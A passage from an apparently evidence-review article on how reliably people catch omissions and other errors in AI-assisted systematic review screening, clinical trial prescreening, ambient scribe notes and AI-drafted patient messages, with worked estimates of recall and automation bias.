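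Omissions come first in that list partly because it splits wrong information into two categories, hallucinations and accidental inclusions. Physicians reported 64 omissions, but 74 errors in the other two categories combined. They rated nine hallucinations and seven omissions as posing a serious risk. However, they assessed the drafts a median of about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of what the scribe left out.

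In Biro (2025), *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, omissions were the most common error for both commercial scribes tested on 11 scripted consultations. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* reports the opposite pattern for a scribe that used video as well as sound to record simulated medication histories. Of 2,160 details, the scribe got 36 wrong and left out 10.

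| What the machine produced | Missing information as a share of all errors |
|---|---|
| Trial data from three language models | 88% |
| Notes from simulated consultations, first scribe | 83% |
| Notes from simulated consultations, second scribe | 54% |
| Notes from real clinic visits | 45% |
| Medication histories from a scribe with video | 22% |

The range is wide partly because the researchers used different definitions of a complete record. In the Davis pilot, an omission was anything the physician would have included if they had written the note themselves. The details in a medication history are more predictable, which may make it easier for software to avoid gaps.

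Most of these systems are old by current standards. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak ran their tests in April 2025, and the Davis pilot took place in the summer of 2024. More recent evidence comes mainly from clinical records. In November 2026, Lin described omissions as the most common failure in machine-written summaries of patient records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries and mentioned missing information more often than hallucinations.

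Fox and colleagues also audited 565 notes from three commercial scribes. They found at least one omission in 87 notes and only other kinds of fault in another 90, so omissions were still common but affected just under half of the faulty notes.

For data extraction, it is less clear whether newer models leave out as much. The late-2025 models that Kravchuk and colleagues tested made few errors, but the researchers told them which tables to complete, so the test can't show whether a model would have overlooked a table if nobody had asked for it.

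### Whether people miss gaps more often than wrong values

There is a good argument that missing entries are harder to notice than wrong ones. Biro suggests that clinicians can recognise a wrong statement when they read it, but have to recall the consultation to notice that something is missing. Recalling it is harder if they review their notes after seeing several other patients. The test of the two scribes did not measure whether this explanation is correct.

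The argument about memory applies less to data extraction, because the checker can consult the paper. The greater difficulty there is that the checker knows what to look for when a field is filled but not when a row is missing.

Direct measurements are mixed. In the flight simulator, students missed 41% of unannounced events but followed 65% of wrong instructions, so they did better when the automation missed an event than when it gave a wrong instruction. In the prescribing experiment, participants did slightly worse with missing alerts than with wrong ones, but the dangerous medicines were hard to spot. Fox and colleagues cite another study, in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. Physicians reviewing the drafts caught omissions and factual errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each.

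Two other studies that Fox and colleagues cite measured only omissions. In one, clinicians who had the source beside them found 50.4% of the missing information. In the other, radiologists caught an average of 61.8% of the places where words were missing from a text, with individual readers ranging from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to notice than a missing outcome because they often leave a broken sentence.

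So research has not shown that people are generally worse at catching missing information. But none of these measurements comes from data extraction, where the difference could well be larger. A physician can read a short message as a whole and may know what it should contain, while someone working through 70 fields in order has less reason to think about what is absent.

A fair test would alter a result in some checkers' forms and remove the same result from others'. If checkers corrected the altered value more often than they restored the missing one, the difficulty of the result could not explain the difference.

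Missing entries could be the larger problem even if people catch them as often as wrong ones. In the example with four wrong entries and 20 missing ones, a checker who catches 60% of each leaves about two wrong entries and eight missing ones. If the checker catches only 20% of the missing entries, because they check only what is on the form, 16 missing entries remain.

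## Suggested inclusions and exclusions in abstract screening

Wrongly excluding a study is the extreme case of a missing entry, because the review loses every result in it. A wrong inclusion does much less harm. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, cite an estimate of 7 minutes per reviewer to screen a full text, so keeping an irrelevant abstract wastes about that much of each reader's time before the team rejects the paper. Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd (2025), in *LLM4SCREENLIT*, suggest counting one wrong exclusion as heavily as ten wrong inclusions when comparing screening models, though they think each review team should set its own ratio.

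### One relevant study in 920

Suppose a search finds 5,000 records, of which 100 are relevant. A model with a sensitivity of 95% labels 400 records "include" and the rest "exclude".

| Model's label | Records | Relevant | Proportion relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include | 400 | 95 | About 1 in 4 |
| Exclude | 4,600 | 5 | 1 in 920 |

The sensitivity is realistic, but the proportion of relevant records among the inclusions is optimistic. Kataoka, Banno and colleagues (2026), in *TiAb Review Plugin*, tested a Google model in their screening tool on five sets of records. The model found 94 to 100% of the relevant records, but only 2 to 15% of the records it flagged were relevant.

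At 0.9 minutes each, checking the 400 suggested inclusions takes six hours and mostly removes irrelevant records that the team would have rejected at full text. Checking the 4,600 suggested exclusions takes 69 hours, and even a perfect checker would find only five relevant studies, or about one every 14 hours. People tend to miss rare targets, and checkers have even less reason to expect one when the machine has already labelled the record an exclusion.

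Overall accuracy does not show these losses. The model in the example labels 93.8% of the records correctly, but a program that excluded everything would label 98% correctly. Madeyski and colleagues found a real case when they reanalysed a comparison of 18 language models. On a review with 172 relevant records, a small model called gemma:7b was 96.2% accurate but found none of them. Another small model, llama3.1:8b, found 82 of them with a lower accuracy of 91.8%.

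Some tools give graded labels. In *Streamlining Systematic Reviews* (2024), the screening platform Rayyan sorted 12,439 records into five grades, from "most likely to exclude" to "most likely to include". Of the 20 studies that the researchers had included after screening by hand, Rayyan placed nine in the two "include" grades, ten in "undecided" and one in "likely to exclude". A team that discarded the two "exclude" grades would have skipped 8,969 records and lost one of the 20 studies, while discarding the undecided records as well would have raised the loss to 11.

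A model can avoid abstract-stage errors by reading every full text, which would take a person 583 hours for 5,000 records. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), the model gpt-oss-120b found 81% of the studies that human reviewers had included when it screened abstracts first, and 89% when it went straight to the full texts. Skipping abstract screening increased the time from 4.16 to 9.55 hours and the cost of converting documents to text from $37 to $303.

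### How often people miss relevant abstracts

People also miss relevant studies. In a randomised trial that Gartlehner and colleagues published in 2020, one person screening alone missed 13% of relevant abstracts, while two people missed 3%. Of the 100 relevant records in the example, that would be 13 missed by one person and three by two people, compared with the model's five. If two people's misses were unrelated, both would miss 1.7% of relevant abstracts. The trial's figure is slightly higher, perhaps because some abstracts are hard for everyone.

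Wang and colleagues studied a much larger set of decisions, from 25 reviews at one American centre. Two people had independently screened each of 139,467 records. About 10.8% of their individual decisions conflicted with the final list of included studies, and the average ranged from 5.8% to 21.1% across clinical areas.

This figure combines wrong exclusions with wrong inclusions, so it is not a miss rate. In these reviews, one vote was enough to keep an abstract, so at most one of the two reviewers could have excluded any given study on the final list. About 5.5% of records reached that list, so wrong exclusions can make up at most half that percentage, or about 2.7%, of all decisions. At least the other eight percentage points must be wrong inclusions. Many of those were probably sensible, since reviewers should keep an abstract that doesn't contain enough information to rule the study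 out.

The true number of misses could be higher. If both reviewers wrongly excluded a study, it never reached the final list, so Wang and colleagues could not count it. Most tests of screening models have the same weakness, because they treat a human team's decisions as correct.

### What the screener sees before voting

A team can use the same model in several ways, depending on what it shows the screener.

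| What the screener sees | Errors the team can catch | How deference could enter |
|---|---|---|
| The model's label, before voting | The model's errors, if the screener reads every abstract | The screener reads the abstract with an answer already in mind |
| The label, after voting | The model's errors and the screener's own | The screener gives up a correct vote |
| Only records on which two models disagree | Errors that only one of the models made | The team accepts every exclusion on which the models agree |
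| Records ranked by likely relevance | The model's errors, as far down the list as people read | The screener expects late records to be irrelevant, or stops early |
| Nothing | Errors that the person and the model don't share | Deference can enter only when the team settles disagreements |

Seeing the model's label first can make a screener better overall but worse at catching the model's errors. In the example, a person working alone misses about 12 of the 95 relevant records that the model correctly flags. They also miss, on average, fewer than one of the five that it wrongly excludes, if those are no harder to judge than the rest. If labels reduce the 12 misses to three but lead the screener to accept three of the five wrong exclusions, the screener misses six relevant studies in total instead of about 13.

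Labels may also be wrong most often on the records where people most want help. In *AISysRev*, Huotala, Kuutila and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that can show several models' recommendations beside each abstract. They tried it on 137 papers for a review of time pressure in software engineering. The models did well on the six obvious inclusions and 107 obvious exclusions, but made mistakes on the 24 borderline papers. Seven of the 13 papers that belonged in the next stage were borderline. The trial covered only one topic and used small models from 2025.

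A tool can show two screeners the same machine label without making this obvious. Kataoka and colleagues' tool has a "Blind" switch that hides other screeners' votes during abstract screening but leaves the model's decisions visible. If the model has already screened the records, each person sees its estimated probability of inclusion, with the supporting passages highlighted. Agreement between two screeners is then weaker evidence that they are right, as it is when two people check copies of the same pre-filled form. At the full-text stage, however, the tool by default highlights relevant passages in a single colour and hides the model's decision until the team turns blinding off.

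If the screener votes before seeing the label, the label can reveal relevant records they wrongly excluded. In the example, the model would flag about 12 of the 13 relevant records that the screener had excluded. It would also flag 305 irrelevant records, most of which the screener would have excluded correctly. Only about one in 26 of these disagreements would be a real miss, so the screener might get used to dismissing them.

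The opposite disagreement, in which the screener includes a record and the model excludes it, is riskier. The screener will have kept about four of the five relevant records that the model excluded, and might drop them after seeing its label. A team can prevent this by letting screeners change an exclusion to an inclusion after seeing the label, but not the reverse. The team will then have to read some extra full texts.

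Showing people only the records on which two models disagree saves the most work, but nobody sees the mistakes that both models make. *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (Eicher and da Silva, 2026) used two models to screen studies of students' comments on teaching. Neither model had access to the other's answers, and a person settled their disagreements.

At the full-text stage, the researchers used a second pair of models and had a person judge a sample of 60 papers. Among the 53 papers with a clear human decision, the models disagreed on only two, but both wrongly excluded the same four of the 38 relevant papers. Someone who checked only the disagreements would have missed those four, which the researchers recovered because they had also checked papers on which the models agreed.

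If the sample were typical, the models would have jointly excluded about 50 relevant papers out of the 957 they screened. This estimate is very rough because the sample began as a convenience pilot and was not random. It also relies on one person's judgments, and when both researchers judged the same 51 abstracts, they agreed on 36.

If the person screens without seeing the model's labels, the model can act as a separate second screener. If the example team keeps every record that either one includes, it loses only the relevant records that both miss. That is fewer than one if their errors are unrelated, and more if both tend to miss records with vague abstracts. The team must also read at least 305 irrelevant full texts, which takes one person about 36 hours. It can reduce this reading by discussing the disagreements first, but the person then sees the model's decisions.

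The second screener also has to be accurate enough to improve the results. *Assessing the accuracy of machine-assisted abstract screening with DistillerAI* (2019) describes a test in which five professional teams screened the same 2,472 abstracts, using the software as a temporary replacement for one human screener. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.56 alone, a single reviewer scored 0.86, and the machine-assisted method scored 0.87, so the software added almost nothing to one person's work. Current models are much better, but a team still needs to test its model before counting it as a second screener.

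### How a ranking can influence votes

A record's place in a ranking could also influence the screener's vote. Abogunrin and colleagues found reviews that raised this concern, which they call rank-order bias. A screener might include an ambiguous abstract near the top of the list but quickly exclude it near the bottom. No experiment seems to have placed the same abstract early for some screeners and late for others, so the size of the effect is unknown.

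The effect could also reinforce itself. Kataoka and colleagues' tool, like ASReview, learns from each vote and reorders the remaining records. If a screener wrongly excludes a late record because of its position, the software learns from that incorrect vote and may move similar records even further down.

Stopping rules add a more obvious risk, because the team could easily stop while relevant studies remain. Huotala and colleagues suggest, as an example for rapid reviews, stopping after ten exclusions in a row. If one in ten of the next records is relevant, the chance that the next ten are all irrelevant is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If one in 50 is relevant, the chance is 82%. A screener who has begun to exclude late records by habit would trigger the rule sooner.

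Abogunrin and colleagues also report complaints in reviews about a lack of validated stopping rules. Kataoka and colleagues offer a statistical stopping rule that estimates, with a chosen level of confidence, whether the team has found a chosen share of the relevant records, such as 99%. This is safer than counting to ten, but the calculation uses the screener's votes, so if the screener wrongly excludes relevant records late in the list, those votes count as evidence that few relevant records remain.

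### Experiments that changed the suggestion

Only one experiment appears to have randomly varied an AI's suggestions in abstract screening. *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) assigned 977 people to see AI recommendations, AI disapprovals or no AI input. They were Western graduate students, Asian holders of bachelor's degrees and Western professionals. Each person judged abstracts labelled with a prestigious journal, a less prestigious journal or no journal.

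The AI's opinions consistently biased decisions in all three groups of participants. Journal prestige had much less influence, mainly increasing wrong inclusions when an irrelevant abstract carried a prestigious journal's name. Because the study used random assignment and included a group without AI input, it provides the most direct evidence that a suggestion can change a screener's decision. Studies of mammograms and emissions tables support this only by analogy.

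The abstract describes the influence as strong but gives no percentages. It also doesn't separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so it doesn't estimate how often an "exclude" label makes someone reject a relevant study they would otherwise have kept. One group of participants saw recommendations and another saw disapprovals, whereas a real tool gives both and is usually right. People might follow a real tool more closely after learning it is reliable, or less closely if they know the topic well.

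Nobody seems to have measured how often people catch wrong exclusions during a real review. Macnamara (2026) lists AI-induced bias and complacency among the topics that meta-analysis researchers still need to study. The experiment proposed earlier for extraction forms, which compares right, wrong and no suggestions, would also work with abstracts. It would need many relevant abstracts, because wrong exclusions are the errors that matter most.

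### When a disagreement exposes a human mistake

A model's decision can also draw attention to a person's mistake. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (Mäntylä, Matsubara and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model decisions on about 1,000 papers for six software engineering reviews. It attributed five of the 108 disagreements it examined to human error.

In four of those five cases, a person had wrongly included a paper that the model excluded. In the fifth, the model flagged a paper that a person had wrongly excluded. There were 59 disagreements in which the model flagged a paper that a person had excluded, so finding the one wrongly excluded paper meant checking 59.

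That yield is low partly because the human decisions were already good. In four of the reviews, at least two people had agreed on the decisions before the researchers compared them with the models' output. The one wrong exclusion came from a set that one person had screened alone, where a second opinion should be most useful. The researchers also themselves judged which disagreements were human errors, and may have been inclined to defend their original votes.

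van de Schoot, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, in *The hunt for the last relevant paper*, provide better evidence that AI can recover missing studies. In work on post-traumatic stress disorder, several AI-assisted strategies found ten additional relevant studies that traditional methods would probably have missed. The researchers describe the yield as modest. Still, ten studies could change a small review, and a tool that only added suggestions to a completed human search would give nobody a reason to exclude anything.

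### Checking exclusions without seeing the labels

A team with too many exclusions to read can read a random sample of them. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, did this in a review of how language models judge whether software works correctly. Their search found 2,245 separate records. They had Claude Opus 4.8 label each one "include", "maybe" or "exclude", and told it to keep anything uncertain. It kept 178 and excluded 2,067.

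The two researchers then independently screened a verification set of 385 records, containing all 178 that Claude had kept and a random 207 that it had excluded. They could not see Claude's labels or each other's votes. Mixing kept and excluded records was important because a reviewer given only exclusions would know Claude's label for every record. It also made relevant records less rare, at about 30% of the set.

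The researchers agreed on whether to keep or exclude 90.4% of the records. After settling their differences, they kept 115, and Claude had kept 114 of those. The paper therefore reports a recall of 99.1% for the verification set.

That figure doesn't apply to the whole search, because the set contains every record that Claude kept but only a tenth of those it excluded. One miss in the 207 sampled exclusions implies about nine more among the 1,860 that nobody checked, so Claude's recall for the whole search would be 114 out of about 124, or 92%.

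Even this estimate is very uncertain. Mughal and Bilal give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 50 for the number of misses in the unchecked records, which corresponds to a recall of 69% to 99%. The single miss was a borderline record that the researchers kept only after discussing the full text. If they had excluded it, the estimate would have fallen from nine to zero.

Some of those misses might not have affected the final review. The researchers included 54 of the 114 separate papers they read in full. If the nine missed records had passed at the same rate, about four would have been included. The researchers also searched the references and citations of their included studies, which added 29 papers. A team that does this can check whether the model had excluded any of the new papers.

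*ReviewPilot* (2026), which describes a system for automated screening and extraction, also had people screen records without seeing the system's output, but in a smaller test. Two annotators per topic labelled the titles and abstracts of 87 records on a biomedical topic and 90 on human-computer interaction. On the biomedical topic, the system agreed with each annotator more than the annotators agreed with each other. On human-computer interaction, its agreement was higher than theirs with one annotator and lower with the other.

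These results show that the system's judgments matched a person's about as well as another person's did. They show little about the studies the system missed, because the researchers built the test sets from the first 30 results of separate searches, not from a sample of the studies the system excluded.

Finding no relevant records in a sample of exclusions can also falsely reassure a team that the model missed none. In the example, a team that reads a random 10% of the 4,600 exclusions has a 59% chance of finding none of the five relevant records. That result would also be compatible with as many as 35 misses. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five, the team would have to read about 2,070 exclusions, which would take one person 31 hours.

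Larger searches make the problem worse. *SciLitBench* (2026), a collection of records for testing review software, reports a manual review of 500 of the 36,816 records that its chosen system had excluded. Even if a sample of that size contained no relevant records, about 270 could remain among the excluded records, compared with the 1,819 that the researchers included at this stage.

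## Machine-drafted clinical notes, messages and chart abstractions

Hospital staff do a similar kind of screening when they look for patients who could join a clinical trial. They compare each patient's chart (the full set of medical records) with the trial's eligibility criteria. Software can now read the chart first. It can also draft a doctor's reply to a patient or a consultation note. In each case a person approves a machine's reading of a source, as a reviewer does with a pre-filled form. None of these people were working on systematic reviews, so the results apply to reviewing only by analogy, and the analogy is closer for some tasks than others.

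| Task | What the machine reads | What the person can check against | Does the person already know the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extraction for a review | A trial report | The same report | Rarely |
| Finding patients for a trial | A patient's chart | The same chart | Not usually |
| Replying to a patient | The patient's message, sometimes with the chart | Both, plus medical knowledge | Often |
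| Writing up a consultation | A recording of the conversation | Memory, and the recording if it still exists | Yes |

Consultation notes differ most from data extraction. The clinician was in the room and may recognise an invented symptom from memory, which a reviewer cannot do with a trial they had no part in. But the clinician may have nothing else to check the draft against. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, reports that products differ in whether they keep the recording and the transcript, and it favours automatic deletion where appropriate. Clinicians also often check drafts between patients, whereas a reviewer can usually come back to a difficult paper the next day.

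### Reading cancer charts with and without AI

Prescreening, in which staff search charts for patients who might be eligible for a trial, is the closest of these tasks to data extraction. In 2026 Ravi Parikh and colleagues published a randomised trial of AI-assisted prescreening in *Nature Communications*. Clinical research coordinators recorded details such as cancer stage, previous treatment and biomarkers (tumour features, such as mutations, that help determine which drugs might work). They read some charts with AI annotations and some without.

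Parikh's *How Human-AI Teams Can Transform Clinical Trial Eligibility* reports that the coordinators were 76% accurate with the annotations and 71% without them. They took about 37 minutes per chart either way.

An earlier report on the first 74 charts, *Human-AI teams to improve accuracy and timeliness of oncology trial prescreening*, describes the design. Each chart had 13 items to fill in. For blocks of 20 charts, the researchers randomly assigned two coordinators to work with or without the AI. Two or three clinicians decided the correct answers without knowing which method had produced which answers. The charts had no names, so the coordinators depended on the written record, much as reviewers do.

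On a 13-item chart, the final gain of five percentage points is about two-thirds of an item. This gain doesn't directly show how many patients the coordinators classified correctly, because one wrong item can exclude an eligible patient, but a patient who fails several criteria will still be correctly excluded despite one.

The interim report also scored the AI's answers before anyone had checked them, which Gartlehner and colleagues' results for live reviews did not include.

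| Method, first 74 charts | Accuracy | Wrong items per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 63.5% | 365 |
| Coordinator alone | 76.7% | 233 |
| Coordinator with AI | 78.7% | 213 |

Based on these figures, the coordinators must have corrected at least 152 of the AI's 365 errors (42%), even if all 213 remaining errors came from the AI. If they had simply accepted its answers, their accuracy would have fallen to 63.5%, so on average they were checking them.

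The coordinators still seem to have missed a good part of the AI's possible benefit. If their errors and the AI's were unrelated, both would have been wrong on only about 85 items in 1,000, so someone who always recognised which answer was right would have been 91.5% accurate. The highest achievable accuracy was probably lower, because some facts are hard for both people and software to find.

Winship Cancer Institute's *Study shows AI can help identify more patients for cancer clinical trials* reports that in the completed trial, too, AI alone was the least accurate and people assisted by AI were the most accurate. However, *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which people working with AI outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

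### Where the annotations made coordinators worse

The average gain hid large differences between items. Parikh reports that accuracy on biomarkers rose from 81% to 91% with AI, which cut errors by about half. But accuracy fell for ECOG performance status, which rates how well a patient can manage everyday activities. A patient's status can change as the illness progresses, so a chart may contain several values from different dates. A machine that picks the wrong one makes the same sort of mistake as entering a six-month pain score in a 12-week field.

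Parikh attributes the harm to automation bias because coordinators did worse with the AI than without it on items where it was badly wrong. This is stronger evidence than a low score under wrong suggestions, since the trial also measured how well coordinators handled the same items without help. However, it compares results by item rather than by individual answer. With 13 items, one could look worse by chance, although the AI's poor performance on the affected items makes bias a more likely explanation.

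Sceptical coordinators also made the opposite mistake. On some items they overrode correct AI answers, and their final answers were less accurate than the AI's own. Parikh calls this confirmation bias. In a pre-filled form, it would raise the false correction rate. Telling coordinators to be more suspicious in general might therefore improve accuracy on performance status but reduce it on other items. Telling them which items the AI handled badly would make more sense.

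In the first 74 charts, the median time was 34.1 minutes with AI and 43.9 minutes without it, and the interim report concluded that AI could speed up prescreening. By the end of the trial, the two times were nearly identical. Parikh suggests that staff spent less time finding information and more time checking the AI's work, and that this may have protected them from relying on it too much. That is plausible, but the total time per chart would look the same if staff had ignored the annotations and read the chart as usual. The improvement on biomarkers suggests that they used at least some of the annotations.

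The trial's main weakness is that it may have included only two coordinators, the number mentioned in the interim report. If so, it cannot show how coordinators in general respond to AI, and one unusually trusting or suspicious person could have produced much of the pattern across items. The trial also took place at a single cancer centre. Winship Cancer Institute describes hundreds of patient records in the completed trial, so the average gain is unlikely to have depended on which patients were included. The trial's funder, Mendel.ai, had no role in its design or analysis.

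The two coordinators' agreement may also have hidden errors. Before the trial they gave the same answer on 86% of items, but people working alone got only 76.7% right in the first 74 charts. If the coordinators were about as accurate before the trial, they must have agreed on wrong answers for roughly one item in ten or more, and comparing their forms would not have revealed those errors.

### What a 43-second check can contain

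A different prescreening system saved far more time. *AI-assisted workflow enables rapid, high-fidelity breast cancer clinical trial eligibility prescreening* (Rosenthal, Hahesy and colleagues, 2025) tested MSK-MATCH, which uses a language model to compare patients' records with a trial's criteria. The system processed 88,518 documents from 731 patients across six breast cancer trials. It settled 61.9% of cases by itself and sent the other 38.1% to people. For those cases, eligibility forms pre-filled with the AI's explanations cut the time per case from 20 minutes to 43 seconds.

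The average patient had about 121 documents. Nobody could read them all in 20 minutes, so people screening manually must already have been searching and skipping. But 20 minutes is long enough to open several documents and check whether a later one contradicts the first. In 43 seconds, a person reading 240 words a minute can read about 170 words if they spend no time thinking or clicking, which is enough for an explanation and perhaps one short passage from the record.

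Sometimes the checker needs to read only one passage. Suppose a trial excludes patients whose cancer has spread, and the AI quotes a biopsy report that found cancer in the bone. If the quotation is accurate and comes from the right patient, the checker can safely agree that the patient is ineligible. Confirming that someone is eligible takes more work because every criterion must be met. With ten criteria, a 43-second check allows about four seconds for each. Some criteria also require that the record contain no mention of something, such as previous chemotherapy, and a quotation cannot establish that it is missing from the whole record.

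A short check can also fail when the evidence seems decisive. The AI might quote a scan report that calls a spot on the bone suspicious, when a biopsy two weeks later showed it was harmless. The quote is accurate but the conclusion is wrong, and a checker can find the error only by opening the later report. The tool's supporting quote in the back pain trial had the same flaw because it left out the footnote about standard errors.

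Rosenthal and colleagues report that the whole workflow was 98.6% accurate, with a sensitivity of 98.4% and a specificity of 98.7%. These results suggest that such a short check need not produce bad decisions, but they combine the cases that people checked with the larger number that nobody checked.

The overall accuracy of 98.6% limits how many errors could have remained in the checked cases. If each patient counts as one case, people checked about 279 and the system settled about 452, so about ten decisions were wrong altogether. Even if all ten were among the checked cases, about 96% of the checked decisions were right. Judging the checkers from this would also require knowing how often the AI's suggestions were wrong before they looked.

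| Wrong AI suggestions among 279 checked cases | Wrong decisions left, at most | Lowest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0% |
| 28 | 10 | 64% |
| 56 | 10 | 82% |

The workflow matched or exceeded both the AI-only and the human-only comparisons, and there are two possible explanations. If the system sent people its hardest cases, its suggestions on those cases may well have been wrong often, and the checkers must have corrected them well in very little time. But if the suggestions were nearly always right, the checkers could have achieved the same result by approving every one. Only a score for the AI's suggestions before people checked them would show which explanation is correct.

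The team also had little need to keep the checks so short. If each case took 20 minutes by hand, screening all 731 patients would have taken about 244 hours. Checking 279 of them for 43 seconds each takes a little over three hours. Checking each for five minutes would take 23 hours and still save 90% of the time, because most of the saving comes from the cases that nobody reads. A review team with a similar tool could likewise take the time to open the paper for the doubtful fields.

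In chart abstraction for research, staff copy data from patients' records into a form. *AI-Assisted Clinical Data Abstraction From Electronic Health Records* reports high agreement between a language model and human reviewers on this task, and a time saving of over 90%. The model also found an outcome that the reviewers had missed. But this comparison did not test how well a person checks the model's answers.

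### Errors that physicians left in drafts to patients

The most discouraging result comes from a study of message drafts. Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the physicians came from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area and missed an average of two-thirds of the errors. Only one physician addressed the errors in all four drafts.

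Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the errors:

- a misspelled medicine name
- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

Each error was inadequately handled by 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). Fifteen missed the ketoacidosis, although the child's symptoms were typical. For each of the four drafts, 35% to 45% of physicians sent the reply unchanged.

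That is seven to nine people per draft, fewer than the number who missed the error, so at least four physicians edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. They may have softened the tone or added a sentence about follow-up. An edited draft therefore does not show that anyone checked the medical content, just as a reviewer who tidies the wording of a trial's setting may not have checked its standard deviation.

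The clot and the ketoacidosis were hard to find by reading the draft alone. A reply about stomach bugs can seem sensible, and the physician would see the danger only by comparing it with the symptoms the parent described. Neither the draft nor the patient's message would show that the vaccination advice was out of date, so the physician had to know the current guidance or look it up.

The physicians nevertheless liked the drafts. Afterwards, 95% said the drafts were helpful, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance, 80% said it reduced their mental workload and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Most of those who called the drafts safe had just sent a fictitious patient a message with a serious mistake in it. As with the pathologists, how satisfied the physicians were with the help was a poor indicator of how well they checked it.

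Biro and colleagues suggest that vigilance may have dropped because most drafts were sound, but that can only be part of the explanation. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, a rate of 22%, which is higher than that of any system in Kravchuk and colleagues' extraction test. The 14 good replies also gave physicians little opportunity to learn to trust the software. They may already have trusted it before the study, or hurried because nothing was at stake.

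The experiment also had no group writing replies from scratch, so it measured how often physicians caught errors, not how many the AI caused. A physician working without a draft might also have missed the signs of a clot, but would have had little reason to mention stomach bugs unless they had made the wrong diagnosis themselves. The patients were invented, so physicians could not draw on years of knowing them.

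### Drafts that clinicians ignore

Clinicians using such software at work do not accept everything it writes. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined 23 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the pilots inside real record systems, clinicians typically used 12% to 20% of the drafts, though use reached 36% in the later phase of one. In that pilot, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing.

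*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a larger set of logs. The 75 health professionals it followed in New York for most of a year used 19.4% of the drafts. The system wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that never received a reply.

Rejected drafts are limited evidence of careful checking, because clinicians may reject a draft for being too long, too cheerful or unnecessary, and may still miss an error in one they like. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance, which suggests careful reading. Their reading time went up, their replying time did not change, and their messages became longer. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message, which reviewing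 the drafts might cancel out. How long doctors spend editing is still an open question, and Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists it among the researchers' plans for future work.

Discarding a draft message also takes little effort when the clinician can write a three-line reply instead. A reviewer who distrusts a pre-filled form with 70 fields has to do an hour or two of extraction to replace it. The low use of message drafts is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would be equally choosy about pre-filled forms.

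In a simulation that Hu and colleagues include, with 100 invented messages from cancer patients, about 7% of the AI's drafts risked severe harm or death if sent unedited. If doctors used all the drafts and caught dangerous errors as often as the physicians in Biro's experiment did, four or five of the 100 patients would receive a dangerous reply.

### Reviewing AI notes and dictated notes

An ambient scribe's note gives clinicians more text to check than a message does. There is little research on what clinicians change in these notes, and O'Kane and colleagues found few measures of editing. In simulations, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. For a doctor who sees 25 patients, that would come to nearly two hours a day, which makes skimming tempting.

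Logs from record systems show notes getting longer while clinicians type a smaller share of the text, so more of the machine's wording ends up in the record. The logs look the same whether clinicians read that wording and agreed with it or stopped reading before the end.

Counting edits would not fully solve the problem either, because a consultation has no single correct note. When different scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. A clinician who rewrites a paragraph may be correcting a mistake or may just prefer a different emphasis. Edits to extracted data are easier to interpret, since changing 2.9 to 21.3 is plainly a correction.

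The best evidence that human review can work comes from speech recognition software, an older technology that transcribes a clinician's dictation without summarising it. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study in which review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. These figures are apparently the share of notes with at least one such error. If so, reviewers removed all such errors from at least about 88% of the notes that had them.

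| What people checked | Faulty before checking | Faulty after checking | Share corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated notes | 63.6% of notes | 7.8% | At least 88% |
| Cancer charts, interim report | 36.5% of items | 21.3% | At least 42% |
| Message drafts containing an error | 100% of drafts | About 67% | About 33% |

The table cannot show that one group was more diligent than another, because the rows count different things and some errors were harder to find than others. Even so, the gap between dictated notes and message drafts is large enough to deserve attention.

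Part of the difference may be due to who did the reviewing. O'Kane and colleagues do not say who reviewed the dictated notes, but hospitals have often employed professional transcriptionists to correct dictation before the clinician signs it. Someone whose whole job is to compare text with a recording will probably find more errors than a physician clearing an inbox. In a review team, the nearest equivalent to the transcriptionist would be a trained extractor with the trial report open and no other task to do.

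The errors were also far more common. When nearly two notes in three contain a serious mistake, a reviewer soon learns to expect one. AI-written notes contain fewer serious mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues report invented information in 1.47% of sentences, and 44% of those sentences could cause major harm. If a note has 30 sentences and the errors fall independently, about 18% of notes would contain invented information that could cause major harm. Omissions would add to this figure, but a clinician could still sign several notes in a row without meeting a dangerous error.

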